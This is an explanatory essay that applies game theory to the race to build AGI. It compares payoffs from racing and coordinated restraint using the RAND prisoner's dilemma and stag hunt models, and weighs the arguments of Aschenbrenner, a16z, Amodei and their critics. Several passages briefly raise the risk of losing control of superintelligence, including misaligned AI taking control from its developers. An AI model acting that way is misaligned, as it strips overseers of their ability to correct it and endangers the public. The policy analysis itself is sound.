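# Coordinated AI development versus racing: which pays more, and what first-mover advantage changes

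## What is being compared: the payoffs from racing and from restraint

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are competing to build it, and governments back them with industrial policy at home and export controls abroad. Whoever builds it first may gain markets, influence over technical standards and military leverage. But rushing can divert time and computing power from making a system safe to making it more capable, and a failure could hurt people far beyond the company or country that caused it. Competitors can race to be first or agree to go slower together. Which choice has the higher payoff is a question for economics and for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

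In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and other industry leaders soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. At the end of the month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

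Racing means developing AI capability as fast as possible, putting speed ahead of safety work where the two conflict. Restraint, or pacing, means deliberately developing capability more slowly than one could, or pausing entirely. Coordination is restraint that several competitors undertake together, by agreement or under a rule that binds them all. A competitor defects if it speeds up, openly or in secret, while the others continue to show restraint.

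The payoffs from racing and restraint can be compared in two ways. The first compares how the competitors do when everyone races with how they do when everyone restrains. The second holds the rivals' behaviour fixed and asks whether a single competitor gains by speeding up. The answers often differ. A lab may gain by speeding up even if a race would leave all the labs worse off than mutual restraint, so proof that they would all be better off going slowly is not evidence that any of them will.

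### Whose payoffs count

In Gan's model, the racers are AI companies. Each lab's payoff consists of its own enterprise value and its chance at a commercial prize, and the joint payoff is the sum over the labs. That sum excludes the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, so the best outcome for the labs together may not be the best for society. Fudenberg and Koh also study profit-maximizing firms. In their model, a disaster affects the two firms only by ending their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about wider social losses.

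Countries have more at stake than companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states whose self-interest lies in survival, prosperity and position in the international system. The biggest difference from the company models is the size of the worst outcome. A company destroyed in a catastrophe loses only its own value. For states, the paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and lets the loss from uncontrolled AI exceed 1, since the collapse of a civilization could be worse than any strategic victory is good. A government and a company can therefore assess the same risk correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about speed.

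Counting the payoffs to everyone adds reasons for both speed and restraint, because consumers gain from getting AI early and bystanders lose in a catastrophe. Most of the models establish only that an outcome is better for all the competitors, not that it is better for the world.

### A model with two countries

RAND, an American research organization, has published the simplest model that keeps the two comparisons apart. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two identical countries that steer their own companies. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the terms above, it restrains or it races. Exactly one country then develops AGI first. Four quantities determine what each receives:

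- A is the payoff to the country that arrives first.
- B is the payoff to the country that arrives second and adopts the technology later.
- c is a shared cost, standing for the added risk of catastrophe, which both countries bear if either of them races.
- x is the chance that a restrained country still arrives first against a racing one. It lies between 0 and 0.5. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

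The first-mover advantage, A − B, is the extra value of arriving first rather than second. One can read c as an expected loss. For example, if racing adds a 5 percent chance of losing something worth 100, then c is 5. One of the two countries always reaches AGI in this model, so restraint only means getting there more slowly, and the model can't be used to evaluate a permanent ban.

Take a country whose rival restrains. If it restrains too, it expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it races, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that racing is the better choice when

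(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The expected gain from racing is the extra chance of arriving first multiplied by the value of arriving first. This gain is compared with the risk that racing adds.

If the rival races, both countries bear the shared cost c whatever this country does, so c does not affect the decision. Restraint yields xA + (1 − x)B − c and racing yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever first place is worth more than second. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the rival does, exactly when the inequality above also holds.

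As an illustration, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent. First place is worth 60 more than second, so the higher chance is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives the payoffs for a small shared cost and a larger one.

| Position of the country | Formula | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
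| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| It restrains while the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

With c = 5, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does: 77 beats 70 if the other holds back, and 65 beats 53 if the other races. So both race and get 65 each, though they would get 70 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better to confess, although both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here, where racing counts as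 defecting, those payoffs are 77, 70, 65 and 53. The distances between the numbers do not matter for the diagnosis, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask readers to put little weight on the distances in their own payoff table.

With c = 20, a country no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival, because it gets 62 from racing and 70 from restraint. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 50 compared with 38 for restraint. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice. The name refers to two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game.

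Game theorists describe the difference in terms of equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. The stag hunt also has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, while the prisoner's dilemma has only mutual racing.

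Even when mutual restraint is an equilibrium, the countries may not reach it. Suppose a country thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. By racing, it gains 12 whatever the rival does, but it loses c only if the rival restrains, because a rival that races has already caused that loss. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever 12 exceeds q × c. At c = 20, a stag hunt, a country must be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will restrain before restraint is better for it too. At c = 5, a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better even if the rival is certain to restrain. Better information about the rival can therefore lead a country to restrain in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change, for instance through penalties.

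Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but in their model the size of the prize favours racing only to the extent that it widens the gap between first and second. If A rises to 160 and B to 100, racing still gains 12. If B alone rises from 40 to 80, because latecomers can copy or buy the technology cheaply, racing gains only 4. That is less than even the small shared cost of 5, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If B exceeds A, coming second is better than coming first, and restraint is best whatever the rival does.

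The chance x matters as much as the gap. If a restrained country had only a 10 percent chance against a racer, it would gain 24 by racing, and the larger cost of 20 would no longer deter it. With a 45 percent chance, it would gain 3.

Mutual racing is stable largely because the model assumes that a second racer adds no risk beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those a richer model might change. Suppose the shared cost is 20 with one racer and 35 with two. Each country then gets 35 from mutual racing, while a country that restrains against a racing rival gets 38. Restraint becomes the dominant strategy, so a country should hold back even if it is sure that its rival will race. If two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one, which is a factual question, the game can change from a stag hunt to one without conflict.

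### What an earlier arrival is worth

The RAND model cannot test whether the competitors do better by restraining together, because its assumptions guarantee that they do. The two countries receive a combined A + B, which is 140 in the example, regardless of who arrives first or when. Racing can shift the larger part from one country to the other, but it cannot increase the total, and it reduces each country's payoff by c. Mutual racing therefore leaves each country worse off than mutual restraint by exactly c, for any positive c.

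The model includes no reward for arriving early. Most people and firms would rather have a benefit now than in ten years, and economists express this with a discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value for each period of delay. Abraham and colleagues define A as a present value, which is already discounted, but they use the same A whether countries race or show restraint. Gan discounts the labs' stakes by 0.25 percent for each month of waiting, or about 3 percent a year. At that rate, if mutual restraint delays AGI by two and a half years compared with mutual racing, the 70 that each country expects in the example shrinks to 65. With c = 5, any longer delay makes both countries better off racing together. With c = 20, the delay would have to exceed eleven years.

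Past that point there is no dilemma, because racing is both each country's best choice and the best outcome for the pair. Game theorists call this deadlock. The RAND report reaches the same case in its appendix by letting c fall below zero, as it would if both countries' gains from haste outweighed the added danger. At c = −5, the payoff from mutual restraint is still 70, while the payoff from mutual racing is 75. Abraham and colleagues call a negative c implausible. Readers who expect large benefits from early AGI and little extra danger from speed will disagree, and much of the case for racing starts from this disagreement.

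Fudenberg and Koh leave the comparison open. In their model each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so equal progress makes both firms richer. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top development speed. The firms run no risk as long as the more capable of them stays within what safety research has covered. If they go faster they face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not happened yet. For two firms that start level with safety, keeping pace with safety forever beats racing forever when the hazard of racing is above

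(1 − g)(α − β).

Two firms gain from restraint when the hazard from racing exceeds the profit growth that restraint gives up. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the top speed. Restraint then lowers their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so they do better racing unless the hazard is above 5 percent a year. (When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would give the same payoff from racing.) This condition determines only whether the pair gains from restraint, not whether either firm would stick to it.

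### When the countries choose more than once

Real competitors set their pace repeatedly, so they can retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can follow a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. The threat deters defection if the players value future payoffs enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the probability that the game continues for another round the "shadow of the future" and explains that it works just like discounting, since a payoff that may never come counts for less, as a late one does. John Nash made the point in comments on a draft of Flood's original report.

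The race to AGI differs from the textbook game in that AGI arrives once. Abraham and colleagues build this into a repeated version. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p. The countries then collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. With probability 1 − p AGI does arrive, the countries receive the payoffs in the table, and the game is over. The interim returns are C for each country if both restrain and D for each if both race, while a country that races alone receives F. Under grim trigger, mutual restraint holds when

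c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the countries lose when one defects. Both will then race until the end, so the shared loss is certain. They also lose the difference between C and D in each remaining round, and p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is what the defector gains before its rival reacts. If AGI arrives in the round of the defection, the defector has a better chance of reaching it first, and otherwise it gets one round of the lone racer's higher returns.

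Suppose the interim returns are zero and c is again 5, the value that gave a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. Restraint is then worth 70, and defecting is worth 65 + 12(1 − p), where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in each round. If that chance is 10 percent, the defector expects 66.2 and restraint holds, although it failed with the same payoffs in a single round. If the chance is 50 percent, the defector expects 71 and restraint fails. The payoffs are equal when the chance is 5/12, or about 42 percent. The threat of later punishment does little to deter a country that expects the game to end before the punishment starts.

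When AGI is far off, the interim returns outweigh everything else, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint can last so long as C is larger than D. This condition fails if faster progress by both sides brings both of them better products and higher profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. D is then larger than C, and a long wait works against restraint. Fudenberg and Koh still find that the threat of mutual racing later can give firms a reason to pace themselves now. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant policy is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play made the competition worse, and so did adding the prospect of preemptive strikes. Cooperation became possible only when the model included cumulative risks such as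 misuse and loss of control.

Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI, the same in every round, but acknowledge that it may well rise as knowledge accumulates. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive, grim trigger's threat loses force, whether or not anyone knows the date. If both countries could foresee the round in which the threat stops working, each would expect the other to defect in that round. Neither would then have any future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both would defect then too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round back to the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this kind of unravelling unrealistic, since each player would have to calculate the exact date and be sure that the other had done so too. Nobody can predict the arrival of AGI that precisely.

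The model doesn't set the length of a round in months. For deterrence, a round lasts as long as a country can race before its rival notices and responds. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each quarter of a year. If the rival responds within one quarter, defection is worth 66.2, less than the 70 from restraint. If the rival takes six quarters, there is a 47 percent chance that AGI arrives before it responds, and defection is worth 70.6.

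## The case for racing: being first is worth the risk

Whether racing pays depends on the sizes of A, B, c and x, and people who favour racing hold definite views about them. The best-known statement of their case is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Aschenbrenner (2024) published soon after leaving OpenAI. The White House argued for national leadership in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, oppose slowing down, as does the economist Tyler Cowen. They disagree about how to race. Aschenbrenner would tighten security at the leading laboratories and bring them into a national project, while Horowitz wants capable models that anyone can download.

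### A lead of months could become permanent

AGI could do AI research, so the first country to build it could use it to develop better AI. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the essay, predicts that vastly superhuman systems will arrive about a year after AGI and then speed up every branch of science and technology, including weapons.

A short lead matters because progress after AGI would be fast. If automated researchers work ten times as fast as people, a country that reaches AGI six months before its rival will have made the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace by the time the rival gets there. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with newer technology routed Iraq's large army with few losses. Such a lead would be decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to impose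 terms on rivals or shut them out for good.

In the terms of the RAND model, Aschenbrenner thinks A − B is enormous, mainly because B is so low. He fears that a China with superintelligence could establish a totalitarian order that nobody could overturn, and a negative B represents that outcome better than a small positive B. In the earlier stag hunt, with A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 20, racing gained a country 12 when B was 40, which was less than the shared cost. If B is −100, racing gains 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is more than the shared cost, so racing is again the best choice whatever the rival does. If his argument is sound, a country has reason to race even against a rival that holds back, though both are still worse off if both race than if both hold back.

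The Action Plan makes the less dramatic argument that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account, describes executive orders that ease the building of infrastructure and the export of American AI. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* similarly argues that whoever supplies the open models others build on can influence the norms embedded in them. By a16z's count, 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. But these benefits come from having widely used AI. Reaching AGI first is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, so the benefits give little support for putting speed ahead of safety.

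One reply to the breakout argument is that the lead would be worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal or stop its missiles, so even a country with a massive economic and military advantage could not safely invade. If Fearon is right, the payoff for second place is far better than −100.

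The other reply grants that the technology is that powerful. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control an AI that can overpower everything else. Aschenbrenner himself calls the control of superhuman AI an unsolved problem and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. If progress is so fast that a six-month lead is worth five years, developers also have only six months to deal with problems that would otherwise have taken five years to appear. So c grows along with A − B. Fear also raises c. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a country may attack because it believes its rival is close to a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible.

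### A rival will not stop

Fudenberg and Koh find versions of the second argument in Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Cowen: the United States can't make China stop, and if China continues, American restraint leaves the danger in place and gives away the lead. In the model, this means that q, the probability that the rival shows restraint, is close to zero.

Prominent advocates of slowing down accept much of this argument. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build AI may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly for that reason. Bauschard thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger of a Chinese lead but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

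China may be racing toward AGI, but this is less clear than the argument for racing requires. Some Chinese companies say they are. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap as a reason a one-sided American moratorium would help China. Chinese open models are also only months behind the American leaders, at a fraction of the cost, according to the introduction to an a16z podcast conversation with Andreessen.

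The Chinese state's own plans focus more on adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 call for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* describes Beijing as betting on the spread of Chinese technology through open models and Washington as betting on control. One company's roadmap is not a national programme, and a country competing for customers would produce the same cheap, capable models as a country racing for AGI. The available evidence shows strong competition from China, but it doesn't establish that the government would refuse a limit on the most advanced systems, which is what matters for q. Amodei applauds the two governments' steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't slow development in either country.

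A rival's plans also depend on what it expects. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that framing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This objection is serious in a stag hunt, where confident talk of an unstoppable rival makes each side doubt that the other will cooperate, but it is much weaker in a prisoner's dilemma.

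Even if a rival is certain to race, joining the race may not be worth the risk, because a second hurried project may add too much danger to the first, as in the earlier example with costs of 20 and 35.

### A comfortable lead can pay for safety later

Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to race now so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later and work on control at the most dangerous stage, when AI is building better AI. The notes on his essay in *AGI as National Security* put the necessary lead at years, not months. In the model, this amounts to claiming that c is small for a leader, because it can use its lead to remove risks that two evenly matched competitors would have to take.

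In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm's progress. If two firms are level and one pauses, the other pushes the frontier forward and the hazard rises anyway. A leader's pause does hold the frontier still. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower races to catch up while the leader advances a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then waits until either safety research or the follower catches up. The hazard remains during the wait because the leader's capabilities are already ahead of safety.

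Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners peaks when two states are close to tied. A clear frontrunner may prefer to pause, but pausing gives the laggard a chance to overtake. If the laggard sees losing control as a small enough harm, it will race, and the frontrunner's caution will put it at a disadvantage.

A leader acting alone can postpone dangerous AI by no more than the length of its lead, since its rival arrives on its own schedule. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese developers are only months behind, American companies can't gain that year by slowing down alone. They need either a much longer lead or an agreement. Anyone persuaded by the breakout argument will also be reluctant to slow down at all, because if six months decides who dominates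 the world, that time is too valuable to give to safety research.

A lead is also useful only if it lasts. Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese government, and he expected Washington to respond with much tighter security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, instead finds commercial deals and looser export controls. Amodei adds that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A company that races to build a lead therefore speeds up its followers somewhat.

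Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a leading company using its lead to improve safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as the company currently winning the race. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to projects that include alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic had already given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points.

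Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leader will give up some of its lead. But six weeks is about an eighth of the shorter period that Amodei thinks would make a large difference, and the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. It may not have cost the company much, either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Across the industry, however, Miles Brundage, in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, sees competition already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. One modest delay doesn't justify confidence that a government or company would give up most of its lead when the stakes were highest.

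The strongest part of this argument is about timing. Cowen objected to a six-month pause in 2023 by asking how much a six-month suspension of social media in 2006 would have taught anyone about its harms (quoted in an essay from CIRSD, a foreign-policy institute). Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Extra time is more useful once there is something to study. Amodei thinks that moment has come, while a supporter of racing can answer that it will come later, with better models and a longer lead.

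### Slowing down protects the companies in front

The fourth argument is about who benefits from a slower pace. Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), compared executives who ask for AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in the interview *Ben Horowitz*, discuss the push to restrict open models and what would follow if a few laboratories dominated AI. Horowitz considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition. He also distrusts state control. The interviewer in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* recalls Horowitz's dismay when he heard in a White House meeting about plans to classify advances in AI.

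As it stands, the RAND model doesn't cover this worry, because its two countries are identical. Suppose a leading company has an 80 percent chance of arriving first if everyone goes slowly, but only 60 percent if everyone races, because a race gives challengers more openings. With A = 100, B = 40 and c = 5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Leader | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 88 | 52 |
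| Both race | 71 | 59 |

The leader prefers mutual restraint, while the challenger prefers to race. A leader's call for everyone to slow down is therefore poor evidence that everyone would gain. Critics can point to Amodei, who promises that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei also wants an antitrust waiver so that American companies can coordinate, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

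The result depends on how dangerous the race is and whether it helps challengers. At c = 20, the challenger gets 44 from mutual racing and does better with restraint. If the race instead raises the leader's chance to 90 percent, the challenger gets 41 even at c = 5. The breakout argument predicts this second case, because it holds that the leading company pulls further ahead once AI speeds up AI research. The claim that a small lead soon becomes permanent is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that racing keeps the market open.

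A slower pace can also favour challengers if the rule limits only the most advanced systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and the follower catches up. Expensive licences or a ban on open models would do more to protect incumbents, so the objection applies more to how a rule is designed than to the pace it sets. Karpf makes Amodei's self-interest a central complaint but still calls an unrestrained race for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes. He concludes that the industry shouldn't set its own pace.

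Open models raise B by making copying easy, so Horowitz's case for them weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a national sprint.

### How much added risk the case can bear

All four arguments leave open how much danger a country should accept. Suppose that a country's decision to race raises the probability of catastrophe by d, and that catastrophe would cost it L. The expected loss is d × L, so racing is the better choice when

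d < (0.5 − x)(A − B) / L.

The table gives the largest added risk at which racing is still worthwhile. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Chance that a restrained country still arrives first (x) | Catastrophe costs as much as the gap between first and second | 5 times as much | 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent | 0.25 percent |
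| 30 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| 0 | 50 percent | 10 percent | 2.5 percent |

Supporters of racing can argue that d is small, or even negative. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Brundage, says the main danger is a long period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Her argument is weakest on transparency, because competitors have reasons to hide their progress, and a fast but secret race would give it little support.

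Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, compared with none under a full pause. They acknowledge large uncertainty in this estimate, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. In one, 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. If 15 percent is right, a country with x at 30 percent whose rival would otherwise hold back gains from racing only if the loss from catastrophe is less than 1.3 times the gap between first and second. Even for a country sure to lose by holding back, the limit is 3.3 times the gap. Someone who regards human extinction as far worse than Chinese dominance can't justify racing at that level of risk.

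If a rival is already racing, d covers only the danger that a second racer adds, which could be much less than 15 percent. Racing is then the better choice for a country if second place is far worse than first and copying won't close the gap, if restraint would sharply reduce its chance of arriving first, and if its own haste adds very little to a danger it can't prevent. Both countries are better off racing than both showing restraint only if the benefits of getting AI sooner also outweigh all the added risk.

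## The case that restraint serves each competitor's own interest

Supporters of racing expect the first country with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task, to gain a decisive lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, and assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do and care most about survival. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the prospect of such a lead makes racing too dangerous. To win, a country would have to avoid war with its rivals, loss of control over its own AI, and an extreme concentration of power at home.

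### A race that is dangerous to win

Nuclear-armed states deter one another because each could retaliate after an attack. An AI that gave one state a decisive lead would have to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate, so they would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the main reason for racing disappears. It might hide the project, but that is difficult when the work requires enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Finally, its rivals might hold back because they still expect to win, but that requires a very close race.

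Aschenbrenner proposes building a long lead and using it for safety work, but a long lead gives rivals a reason to attack. A lead short enough to keep them hopeful of catching up would leave little time for that work. Better security doesn't solve this, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the model have more reason to use force. If Fearon is right that AI won't overcome nuclear deterrence, much of the danger of war goes away, but winning is also worth less.

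If AI can give one country a decisive lead, the danger of losing control of it is also greater, as in the earlier reply to Aschenbrenner. An AI that could overpower every foreign military could also overpower its own country's, and very fast progress leaves little time to replace methods of control that stop working. Katzke and Futerman claim only that loss of control is more likely in a world where racing looks attractive than in one where AI improves gradually. They don't estimate the probability.

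Whoever controlled the winning system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. A race would also make the project secret and rushed, leaving legislators and the public little chance to influence it. So a race meant to protect liberal democracy could end it in the winning country. This danger probably deters governments less than the risk of war or loss of control. A state that cares only about survival has no obvious reason to fear a stronger executive, and the people who would hold the new power might welcome it.

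Katzke and Futerman model the choice between restraint and racing as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If the rival restrains with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q for restraint and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so restraint is better when q exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that monitoring could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

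Katzke and Futerman invented these payoffs to illustrate the game, however, and their 11 percent threshold is low because they think racing alone is nearly as disastrous as racing together. In their game, a country that races against a restrained rival loses 8 compared with mutual restraint, while a country that shows restraint against a racing rival loses only 1 compared with mutual racing. In the stag hunt from Abraham and colleagues' model, with c = 20, these losses were 8 and 12, so a country had to be 60 percent confident that its rival would show restraint. Anyone who thinks a lone racer would probably avoid disaster will want much better monitoring.

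Another of their examples shows why fear of catastrophe isn't enough to make a country hold back. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control. A government that cares about survival will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If it can bring the chance that China builds below 10 percent, it will wait, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before.

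### Three revisions to the payoffs

*Against racing to AGI* also arrives at a stag hunt, but starts from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the dilemma's payoffs three times. The table gives one country's payoffs at each stage.

| | It races alone | Both restrain | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of the race | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
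| With the risks of racing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The change from 2 to 1 for mutual racing reflects five separate risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of its developers, could take control. People could misuse AI that obeys them, or a state could start a preventive war. Rapid change could bring down one institution after another, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI that does what each of them asks. Better alignment techniques directly address only the first risk. The other four also require laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time to build however fast the technology moves.

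Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a system is too dangerous to build or release, and the answer matters only if the developer can stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work. This is a reason to continue development, but it doesn't show that researchers learn more when models are replaced twice as fast.

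The payoff to a lone racer falls from 4 to 3 because a decisive lead may be hard to get. A country with the newest AI might easily overcome one with today's systems, but not one that is a single generation behind. The leader might need to be fifteen generations ahead, and rivals would have many opportunities to steal its models or sabotage its data centres before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would withstand the most determined state attackers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI ever faster, could still open a large gap, but the country that started it would gain a decisive lead only if it kept control of the resulting AI.

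After these two revisions, the paper describes racing as no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival restrains itself, both choices have a payoff of 3, and if the rival races, racing is better, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when the paper raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that countries could share safety research, prevent misuse together and reduce the risk of war. A critic who expects little from cooperation between the United States and China can reject this last revision, and therefore the conclusion.

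But the paper could have derived the stag hunt without it. Its first revision lowers the payoff only when both countries race, although misuse, preventive war and loss of control threaten a lone racer too. If these dangers also lowered the lone racer's payoff by one point, to 2, racing alone would pay less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The disagreement is then about how much danger one racing country creates alone.

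Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race too. They doubt that any rival is certain to race, and take no position on whether to race against one that is. In July 2025 they saw no full race to AGI under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories, and many developers published their models. Stronger competition since then would weaken this evidence, but it wouldn't show that competing is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can hurry and say they are racing even when speed isn't clearly in their own interest.

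### How likely catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives the level of risk at which the game changes. It responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons. A country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve and fire back if attacked, but Ash contends that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 percent.

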